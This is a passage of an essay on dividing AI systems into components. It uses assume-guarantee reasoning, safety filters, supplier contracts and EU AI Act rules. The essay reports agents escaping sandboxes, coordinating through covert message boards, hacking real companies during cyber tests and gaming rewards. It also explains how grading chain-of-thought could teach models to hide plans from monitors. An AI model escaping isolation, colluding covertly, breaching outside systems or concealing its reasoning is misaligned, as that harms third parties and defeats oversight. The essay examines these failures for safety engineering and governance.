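The prompt builder adds 800 tokens of standing instructions, so the longest possible prompt is 200 + 5,000 + 800 = 6,000 tokens. The server's assumption therefore always holds, and the model always receives the whole prompt. The search team can rewrite its tool completely without asking anyone, as long as it keeps its guarantee. If the team wants to return 8 passages, it can guarantee only a maximum of 8,000 tokens, which breaks the prompt builder's assumption, and the check catches the problem before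 release. Without written assumptions, the team might not learn about the problem until the server started cutting off 9,000-token prompts.

If one component guarantees B whenever A holds, and another guarantees C whenever B holds, together they guarantee C whenever A holds. This reasoning can fail when the guarantees depend on each other. For example, a sandbox team might accept a weaker barrier because it expects monitors to catch any escape, while the monitoring team skips sandboxed runs because it expects the barrier to hold. Each decision makes sense if the other team's promise is true, but neither promise has independent support.

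### Why a learned component is different

The promises in the example concern length, which a program can measure. Suppose instead that the owner of a classifier wants to promise that it blocks every request for help with malware. Although the classifier can only block a request or allow it, people disagree about which requests count as help with malware, because a security tester and a criminal may ask for the same script.

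The condition on the inputs is even harder to state precisely. The classifier's owner can only promise that it works on requests similar to those in its tests, and nobody has defined "similar" exactly enough for another component to check it before passing a request on. So when a harness owner changes what goes into each request, nobody can tell from the classifier's interface whether the promise still applies.

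Tests can also only estimate how often the classifier fails. Suppose it misses 1 harmful request in 1,000. If someone tries 1,000 different wordings, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real chance could be higher, because the attacker can learn from each attempt, while the testers measured the 0.1% rate on requests that nobody had adapted in this way. An ordinary program that enforces a limit of 8,000 tokens doesn't have this weakness, however many prompts someone tries.

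A promise of honesty has similar conditions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI system trained through debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The argument for safety rests on four claims:

1. The system has learned to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays it well is honest most of the time.
3. Its honesty will not decline much while people are using it.
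4. The setting in which people use the system can tolerate some errors.

The team that trains the model can gather evidence for the first two claims. The fourth depends on the people who build products with the model. If a product team moves the model from drafting reports, which employees check, to approving payments, the fourth claim may become false even though the model's weights haven't changed. Researchers would also have to solve several problems that the sketch leaves open before the argument became compelling.

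In 2024, Anthropic published outlines of safety cases and judged that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible. It aimed instead for an argument that others can check and that ideally puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Component owners can still use assume-guarantee reasoning to make this weaker kind of argument, but they have to recognize that any assumption may stop being true and decide who will keep testing each one.

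### Isolation as an assumption

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had given each run its own sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent could run code. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many of their sandboxes used the same internal copy of Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages.

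Isolation first failed in May, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. This required no hacking because, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had shared login details for fetching packages, which they also used to read and write notes. More agents found the notes, which became a message board.

In assume-guarantee terms, keeping the agents apart in sandboxes depended on the assumption that nothing one agent wrote to Artifactory could reach another. That assumption was false from the start, because a package service normally stores files and returns them to other users. Testing the boundaries of each sandbox would not have revealed this. The Mars lander had a similar problem, in which a normal signal from one part had a different meaning in another.

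OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July after the agents' activity made it unavailable. The rebuild also happened to clear the message board, but by July 8 the agents had built a new one by writing messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used it between July 8 and July 13. Closing the first channel did not restore isolation, which required closing every possible channel.

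The agents could then pool their discoveries and computing power, so a limit on each agent no longer limited the group. Drexler's services have the same weakness. OpenAI had given each agent a bounded task, but the boundary held only if the agents could not combine their work.

Training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes the habit of communicating spread from those tasks to ones where the tool was switched off. Switching off the tool didn't remove what the model had learned from using it, much as the reward for the Nerdy personality affected answers given without the Nerdy prompt.

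One response is more separation. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment altogether. The incident is partly an argument for better boundaries, since separate package stores that agents could only read from would have closed this channel. Another response is to test whether the agents are actually isolated. By November, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models continually trying to reach the internet and to contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. This tests isolation much better than inspecting each component does, though it will miss any route those models can't discover.

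Isolation also needs repeated testing because people keep changing the system. OpenAI warns in its technical report that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a security gap. On September 20, a model in training used a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

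### Filters and monitors as separate parts

The most practical argument for division is probably that it allows a safety filter to be maintained separately from the model. If users discover a new way to get harmful answers, the filter's owner can update the filter without retraining the model and retesting everything that training could have affected.

A filter can also catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. In Reflection's tests, its Beam model did not refuse or redirect 11.1% of harmful requests. A filter that catches 90% of harmful requests would reduce that to about 1.1%, but only if it works as well on the requests that Beam misses as on the others. If the filter and Beam were trained on similar examples, they may miss the same requests, and in the worst case the filter would add no protection. OpenAI's technical report recommends overlapping, independent controls. Giving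 the filter to a different team doesn't make it independent if that team uses the same base model and labelled data.

OpenAI's measurements after the July incident suggest that the software around a model can greatly affect how safely it behaves. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same cybersecurity test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. These are the company's own results, and it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so they may overstate how well the same safeguards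 would handle an unfamiliar problem.

None of these safeguards was active in the July tests. OpenAI had left out the production classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, and its monitors did not cover these evaluations. A detachable safeguard is easier to update but also easier to leave out. Safety training is harder to revise, but every copy of the weights includes its effects.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as generating the output being monitored. A team that pays for its own computing would have a reason to ask for an exemption, so the requirement needs an owner outside the team.

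Adding safeguards doesn't always make a system safer, either. Perrow warned that safety devices add parts to a system and can create unexpected interactions. A filter that checks requests one at a time may also miss a harmful project split into ten ordinary-looking questions. Catching that requires a component with access to the whole conversation, or several conversations, which gives it a much wider interface and more private data to protect.

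### A rule for every training environment

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. An agent that writes that it plans to steal a password is easy to catch. A grader could also read this reasoning during reinforcement learning and lower the reward whenever it finds a plan to cheat. This might make the model cheat less, but it might also teach the model to cheat without writing down its plan, which would remove evidence that the monitors rely on.

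The owner of a monitor that reads a model's step-by-step reasoning has to assume that other teams' graders haven't shaped that reasoning. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI's guidelines for building reinforcement learning safety cases, published on September 29, 2026, recommend that automated graders not see the reasoning.

Each environment's owner can't decide this separately. All the environments in a training run change the same weights, so a grader in one coding environment could affect how the model writes its reasoning everywhere. That environment's owner might see better behaviour while the monitoring team loses information. Even a small rate of mistakes adds up. If a run uses 200 environments and each independently has a 99% chance of following the rule, the chance that all of them follow it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

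Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders accidentally had access to recent OpenAI models' reasoning during some of their training. OpenAI investigated the consequences and found evidence that the models' reasoning had not become harder to monitor. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, so the damage may have been small. But the accident shows that telling teams about a rule is not enough to ensure it is followed in every environment.

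Enforcing the rule in the shared training software would be more reliable. The software could delete the reasoning before passing an answer to any grader. Parnas would probably have approved, because environment owners would no longer need to know how the rule works. But they would lose some freedom, since a team with a good reason to grade reasoning would need permission. A bug in the shared software could also break the rule for everyone at once. Developers would still have to test for ways around the rule, such as a custom grader that reads the original training logs.

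### Hazards that belong to nobody

Several people at OpenAI saw signs of the message board before the Hugging Face attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using it and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, staff investigating a security alert linked the activity to an evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. Yet when Artifactory failed in early July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed or understand how significant the communication was.

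Divided ownership makes this kind of failure more likely, but it is not a full explanation, because a single large team can also fail to pass on a warning. The people running Artifactory see heavy use by agents as a reliability problem, security staff see an intrusion into one service, and the owners of an evaluation may see an agent trying hard to finish its task. Someone has to be responsible for putting these views together and, in this case, for asking whether supposedly isolated agents were working together.

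OpenAI's September guidelines try to give that responsibility to particular people. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) that the senior leaders in charge of a training run would answer for its safety case and any incident response, and that this would count in their performance reviews. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

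The automatic pause addresses the July failure more directly than the vetoes do. A veto helps only if the person who holds it hears about the problem, and the observations from May did not reach the people who later needed them. With an automatic pause, a warning can have an effect even if everyone assumes it is someone else's responsibility. The pause still depends on a monitor detecting the hazard, and one that watches a single agent at a time might pick up only harmless requests for files.

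Under the guidelines, developers should also track every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers. Otherwise, a team could shut the model down while its output continued to influence other models. This tracking applies the idea of separable data to models and has the same limit, because deleting the output helps only models that haven't yet trained on it.

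## Who is responsible for components supplied from outside?

Teams in one lab share managers who can settle a dispute over a component, but when the component comes from another company, the two sides have only the law and whatever they agreed beforehand. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real companies' systems during tests in environments from the same supplier.

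### What labs buy

Labs buy or borrow components for almost every stage of training and deployment. Data companies such as Surge and Mercor hire people, many of them professionally trained, to write example answers and compare models' replies. Other training text is generated by another developer's model and may carry that model's licence terms, which is why the Olmo team replaced the SwallowMath dataset. Specialist firms build RL environments and evaluations. Smaller developers often start from another company's open weights, and even large labs serve their models partly on other companies' cloud hardware.

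The best-known figures for RL environments describe individual companies, not the whole market. *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (TechCrunch, 2025) cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. According to the same article, Surge reportedly had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, but the company mainly sold human data and was expanding into environments.

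Environments need a lot of checking, whoever builds them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, asked owners to test and fix their environments, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic doesn't say how many came from suppliers.

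Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, to see what such faults can do. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. A lab that buys a faulty environment may therefore get a model that behaves worse, even on tasks unrelated to that environment.

### The breaches in Irregular's test environments

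Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, tests how well AI models can hack. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An established specialist gives a lab expertise it may lack, but a fault in the specialist's environment can affect several labs at once.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test machines did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed:

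- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
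- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

In all these cases, the lab owned the model and Irregular operated the environment, including its connection to the internet. The labs differed in how they learned of the breaches and in how much responsibility they accepted.

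| Lab | Who found the breach | What the lab said about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, by searching its own records | Many factors contributed, but it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible |
| OpenAI | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | The test environment was misconfigured, and OpenAI would review how it works with outside testers |
| Meta | Irregular, which told Meta | Irregular had misconfigured the test |
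| Google | Not clear from public reports, though Irregular says it told all affected labs in late July | The model believed the sites were part of the test, and stopped by itself |

Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It told Irregular and the affected companies on July 27, about three months after the earliest of the three incidents it had found by then. Neither of the two companies it had reached had noticed anything. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar breach, in which its model exploited a real website that had the same name as the fictional target.

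Meta was the most direct in blaming its supplier. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. It did not name the model or the company that was hacked, but Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the hacked company's internal systems.

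Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Gemini got into one system by guessing a password and the other two by using login details it found online. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it didn't need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in, so the checks limited the damage without preventing the intrusions. Google did make sure the three companies knew, according to a statement by its security vice president, Heather Adkins, in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

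### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that internet access was available by mistake. Irregular says its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but missed a little-known domain because of "human oversight". The prompt gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulation, and in most runs the model stayed within the simulation. Irregular says it has fixed the problem, notified the affected parties and expanded its manual review of what models do during tests.

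It also explains why nobody noticed sooner. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and ordinary security monitors help little because they flag the hacking the model is supposed to do. Consistent with this, Anthropic initially found six runs with breaches among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six.

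However, the two companies' accounts conflict. Irregular says that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the labs' disclosures are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. A name that happened to match a real domain can explain the attack on the company with that name, but not the malicious package. The open internet connection is more likely to be the common cause, and fixing one scenario wouldn't necessarily close that connection in others.

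The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objected that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. He also pointed out that Irregular didn't give dates for its corrective measures or say who was responsible for them, so outsiders can't check whether it has carried them out. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

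### Whose failure was it?

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic's prompt depended on the environment being isolated, which only Irregular's network settings could guarantee, and neither company verified that it was. The misunderstanding may have arisen because, according to Irregular, some of its tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so it wasn't safe to assume that every environment Irregular supplied was isolated.

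Irregular's mistake made the breaches possible, but Anthropic controlled several other safeguards. Anthropic did not specify in its prompts which systems Claude was allowed to attack. It had also turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking so that it could measure the model's full ability, which was reasonable only if the environment was sealed. Anthropic later found that the cyber classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.

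Anthropic is also responsible for its models' own behaviour, and blaming only the supplier would leave the problems in that behaviour uncorrected. In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It later withdrew much of this defence. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, its actions didn't meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

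Around the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools. There was no misconfiguration, but the prompt didn't explain how the models could use that access. The institute identified 19 events in which models went outside the test's scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. One organisation owned the environment, the network boundary and the monitoring, which may have made the response faster but didn't prevent the problem.

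### What EU law assigns to providers and modifiers

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the company that places it on the market. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has systemic risk. A provider that hires an outside evaluator is still responsible for the evaluation.

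A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 operations per weight per token:

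- **Original training:** 6 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10¹² = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations
- **One third of that:** 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

A medical software company then fine-tunes all the weights on 3 billion tokens of clinical text. This takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.05% of the original training, so the company doesn't become the provider of a new model. It would have to train on more than 2 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. If it did, its duties as a provider of an ordinary general-purpose model would cover only the modification. For example, it would have to document the clinical data. The original developer would remain responsible for the original model.

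If the modifier doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold for a model without systemic risk at a third of 10²³ operations, about 3.3 × 10²². The medical company would pass that after about 56 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Whether a customer becomes a provider can therefore depend on whether its supplier shares the original model's training compute, which is a good reason to ask for that figure in the contract.

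Computation is easy to count, but it's a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). That would take far less computation than the threshold of a third of the original. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the original computation, and none would pass the threshold if regulators assessed each modification separately.

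A company below the threshold may still have duties for the product it builds. If the medical software counts as a high-risk system, the company is responsible for it as the system's provider, however little it changed the model. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, such a provider must also have written agreements with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are mostly exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

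### What a supply contract would need to specify

The labs' contracts with Irregular aren't public and may include some of the missing terms. But the published accounts show where the companies lacked a shared understanding or a working check.

| Term | What it would settle | What happened in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | Who sets internet access, and who tests it before each run | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other |
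| Scope | Which targets and actions the model may use | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where Claude could look |
| Monitoring | Who watches live runs and can stop them | Breaches at Anthropic and Google went unreported for months |
| Run records | Which version, network settings and safeguards each run used | Anthropic's first search missed a set of affected transcripts |
| Notice | How soon each side must report a fault, and to whom | Irregular told OpenAI two days after Anthropic told Irregular, but whether a contract required this is unknown |
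| Harm to outsiders | Who tells affected companies and who pays | The companies did not answer The Record's questions about possible legal action |

Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept several of these terms. By default, a test must run without internet access, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. The tester should also confirm that the challenge has a solution, because models given an impossible task often look for a solution outside the permitted area. Prompts must state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. That instruction still makes sense if the network settings are wrong.

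These terms mostly concern future tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers also need a right to have past runs checked when a supplier discovers a fault, even if the fault was found during another customer's test. This requires the supplier to record which environment version and network settings each run used. A large lab might get its past runs checked through its relationship with the supplier, but a smaller customer may need the contractual right.

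A contract for training data or RL environments would need somewhat different terms. The supplier should state where the data came from and what licences apply, show that a known correct solution earns the reward, and give notice before changing a grader. The lab needs permission to inspect the grader and the supplier's promise to repair it. Common packaging standards for environments don't cover these points.

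Once a model has trained on a supplier's data, even a good contract can't separate the two. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, then resumed from an earlier checkpoint with changed environments. It could do this because it noticed the problem early. If a lab discovers a supplier's fault after months of further training, going back to a clean checkpoint also means losing everyone else's work since then, and the contract would have to say who bears that loss.

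## When does dividing a system cost more than it returns?

Interfaces, contracts and separate tests all take work, which a developer must do even if it never replaces a component. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) says that engineers generally divide a design to keep its complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to prepare for an uncertain future. The best-known economic argument for division is based on the third reason.

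### Keeping only the successes

*Design Rules* (2000), by Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, treats a new version of a product as an experiment. The new version may turn out better or worse than the current one, and the developer can keep whichever is better. Dividing the product into separate components lets the developer make this choice for each component, rather than having to accept or reject all the changes together.

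Suppose new versions of four components change a product's value by +0.6, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.7. Together they lower it by 0.2, so the developer of an undivided product rejects the new version and gains nothing. Dividing the product lets the developer keep only the two improvements and gain 0.8.

The average advantage is easy to calculate. Let X be the change in value from redesigning the whole system once, and suppose it follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The developer keeps the new version only if X is positive, so the expected gain is

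E[max(X, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Now divide the system into n equal components whose results are independent and add up. For the total variance to stay at σ², each component must have a variance of σ²/n, and therefore a standard deviation of σ/√n. Each contributes an expected gain of 0.4σ/√n, so all n together give

n × 0.4σ/√n = 0.4σ√n

The expected gain is 0.4 standard deviations with one component and 0.8 with four. The experiments are no more ambitious in total, but the developer can keep or reject each component's result separately.

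Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, value a modular design by adding up the net value of experimenting on each module and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. A module's net value depends on how much the results of its experiments vary, what the experiments cost, and how visible the module is to the rest of the design. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, add that the cost of splitting usually rises with the number of modules, because more modules need more rules to make them work together.

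The table assumes a fixed penalty for each component after the first, to account for the work of designing its interface and testing it with the others. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Components | Expected gain | Net gain if each extra component costs 0.1 | Net gain if each costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
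| 16 | 1.60 | 0.10 | −1.40 |

At the lower cost, four components are best and nine are no better than one. At the higher cost, the developer should not divide the system. Costs could also rise faster than this, since the number of pairs of components that might affect each other grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

### The two watchmakers

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a different reason to divide a system in *The architecture of complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts and often have to answer the telephone. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When interrupted, Hora loses only the subassembly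 in progress.

Simon set the chance of an interruption at 1% for each part added and calculated that Hora would make about 4,000 times as many watches. The true figure is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing the error and gives a corrected derivation. If p is the chance of an interruption at each step, the expected number of steps to complete an assembly of k parts is

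S_k = ((1/(1 − p))^k − 1)/p

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each subassembly and makes 111 of them, for a total of about 1,174 steps. She is therefore about 1,973 times as productive as Tempus.

The result depends heavily on how often the watchmakers are interrupted. Hora has to join subassemblies as well as parts, so a watch takes her 1,110 steps even without interruptions, compared with 1,000 for Tempus. By the same formula, Tempus would be faster if the telephone rang less than about once every 5,000 steps.

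Engineers who train a model already have much of Hora's protection without dividing anything. They save checkpoints, so if hardware fails, they lose only the work since the last one. But a checkpoint saves the whole model at one moment, and doesn't let anyone work on a part of it. Hora's subassemblies also stay unchanged when she joins them, whereas further training can change everything a model has learned.

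Simon thought that most complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions within each subsystem are much stronger than those between subsystems. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of the paper, called this a little optimistic. He argued that the connections that cut across subsystems are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way.

### Dividing too finely

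Even in a nearly decomposable system, designers have to guess where the boundaries are. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulates what happens when they guess wrong. The simulated firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, which fall into five real groups, with strong interactions inside each group and a few weak ones between groups. Each decision contributes a value between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each combination of its own setting and the settings of the decisions it interacts with. The firm's performance is the average of all 30 contributions.

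The designers don't know about the five groups. They divide the decisions equally among some number of teams, and in every round each team tries reversing one of its decisions. It keeps the change if its own module improves, without considering the other modules. The researchers ran each arrangement 100 times, starting from an average performance of about 0.5.

| Modules | Average performance after 100 rounds |
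|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663, still rising slowly |
| 5 (the real number) | 0.680 |
| 30 | Moving up and down between 0.565 and 0.575 |

Three or six modules did about as well as five, so a small error in choosing the number of modules mattered little. The two extremes failed in different ways. A single team tried only one change per round, so it improved slowly, but it reached 0.685 by round 1,000. The 30 teams tried 30 changes per round and stopped making progress after about round 10. Each team kept adopting changes that helped its own decision but harmed other teams' decisions, and those teams then made changes that harmed its decision.

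Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who don't know a system's real structure should err towards integration. The conclusion held when firms could also replace their modules with better ones from other firms. It reversed only when replacement was all they did, because copying a large module replaces many good decisions along with the bad ones. A developer that only chooses among finished tools might therefore want smaller pieces than one that keeps improving its own.

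As many as 500 people worked on Intel's Itanium processor, in groups that designed separate modules. When they first fitted the modules together in 1996, the chip was too large to manufacture economically. Later, engineers made slight changes to speed up slow signals in one module, which disrupted the timing of other modules, and the designers of those modules had to start reworking them.

Much of the damage in the simulation occurred because teams could see only their own results. If they had tested each change on the whole firm, they would have rejected many of the harmful ones, but this would have required far more testing. The way firms search also affects the results. Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, replicated the model alongside a rival one and attributed a significant part of the rival model's advantage to changing several decisions at once.

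### Which assumptions fail for trained models

The square-root formula assumes that the gains from separate changes add up. Entanglement often prevents this in an ordinary trained model. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked beneficial, so a rule of keeping every successful change would have accepted all of them. The assumption is more reasonable when training keeps most of the weights separate. For example, replacing BAR's code expert barely affected its scores in most other subjects.

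The formula also works only if the developer knows where to divide the system. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues looked for natural boundaries by grouping the connected parts of trained networks into clusters, but the clusters were highly interconnected. They then trained networks with a penalty that discouraged connections between clusters. The resulting networks used smaller circuits (the sets of connected parts that carry out a task), but their clusters were no more specialised by task. A developer could therefore create clean boundaries inside a network and still be unable to give one side to the maths team and the other to the code team.

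Testing a component can cost as much as testing the whole system, and assuming otherwise may be the most expensive mistake. In the calculation above, four component experiments cost about as much as one experiment on the whole system. But if a mid-training team can judge its new dataset only by training a complete model on it, four experiments take four full training runs. The developer could instead use those runs to test four versions of the undivided system and keep the best, or keep the current version if all four were worse.

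| Full runs spent on the undivided system | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.05 |

One attempt at each of four components has an expected gain of 0.8, which is less than the expected gain from three attempts at the whole system. This assumes the attempts are independent and equally varied, but in practice a team's fourth idea may resemble its first. Still, division loses its main economic advantage if nobody can test the parts cheaply. Small trial runs help when their results predict those of large ones. Merging specialist models takes little computation, but Cohere still found evaluation a bottleneck when it built Command A.

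### The case against built-in structure

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raises a more basic objection in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have ended up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers build in what they know because it helps during a typical project, when available computation is roughly constant. Over a somewhat longer period, computation gets much cheaper, and the built-in knowledge limits how much the system can benefit. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the disappointment of researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game.

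Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to design by hand, so developers should build in only methods that let a system discover that complexity itself. Giving maths and code their own weights goes against this advice, because it builds in a human theory about which knowledge belongs together. The DEMix results fit his prediction, because separate experts for each domain helped small models most.

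Sutton's argument applies less to boundaries around the model, because a safety filter or a rule about who may read a hospital's records doesn't depend on a theory of how the model should think. His argument also concerns what happens over many years, while a company designing its next release has a fixed budget and may reasonably prefer what works best now.

End-to-end training applies the same idea to a sequence of components. Suppose a perception network with weights θ turns camera images into a description z, and a planner uses z to choose how to drive. With separate training, the perception team teaches its network to match labelled descriptions. With end-to-end training, a loss L that measures the quality of the driving adjusts both networks, and the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for perception:

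∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ)

The first factor measures how much each part of the description affects the driving. Misjudging a car's distance by two metres matters a lot when the car is ten metres ahead and hardly at all when it is 200 metres ahead. A simple perception loss counts the two errors equally, while the end-to-end gradient gives much more weight to the first. The vision experiment by Wu and colleagues illustrates the problem with separate training, because a disparity model that scored better on its own test made car detection worse.

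End-to-end training also lets z carry information that no engineer thought to include, such as how a cyclist's posture suggests a turn. But people may no longer be able to interpret z, and its meaning may change after the next training run. The planner's owner then can't replace only the planner, and it is harder to tell which network caused a bad manoeuvre.

### Tesla and Waymo

Automated driving is the most prominent field in which companies have made different choices about whether to divide a system. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described the company's design in October 2025. One neural network takes in camera images, sound, maps, the route and the car's speed, and outputs steering and acceleration. During training, gradients flow from the controls back to the images.

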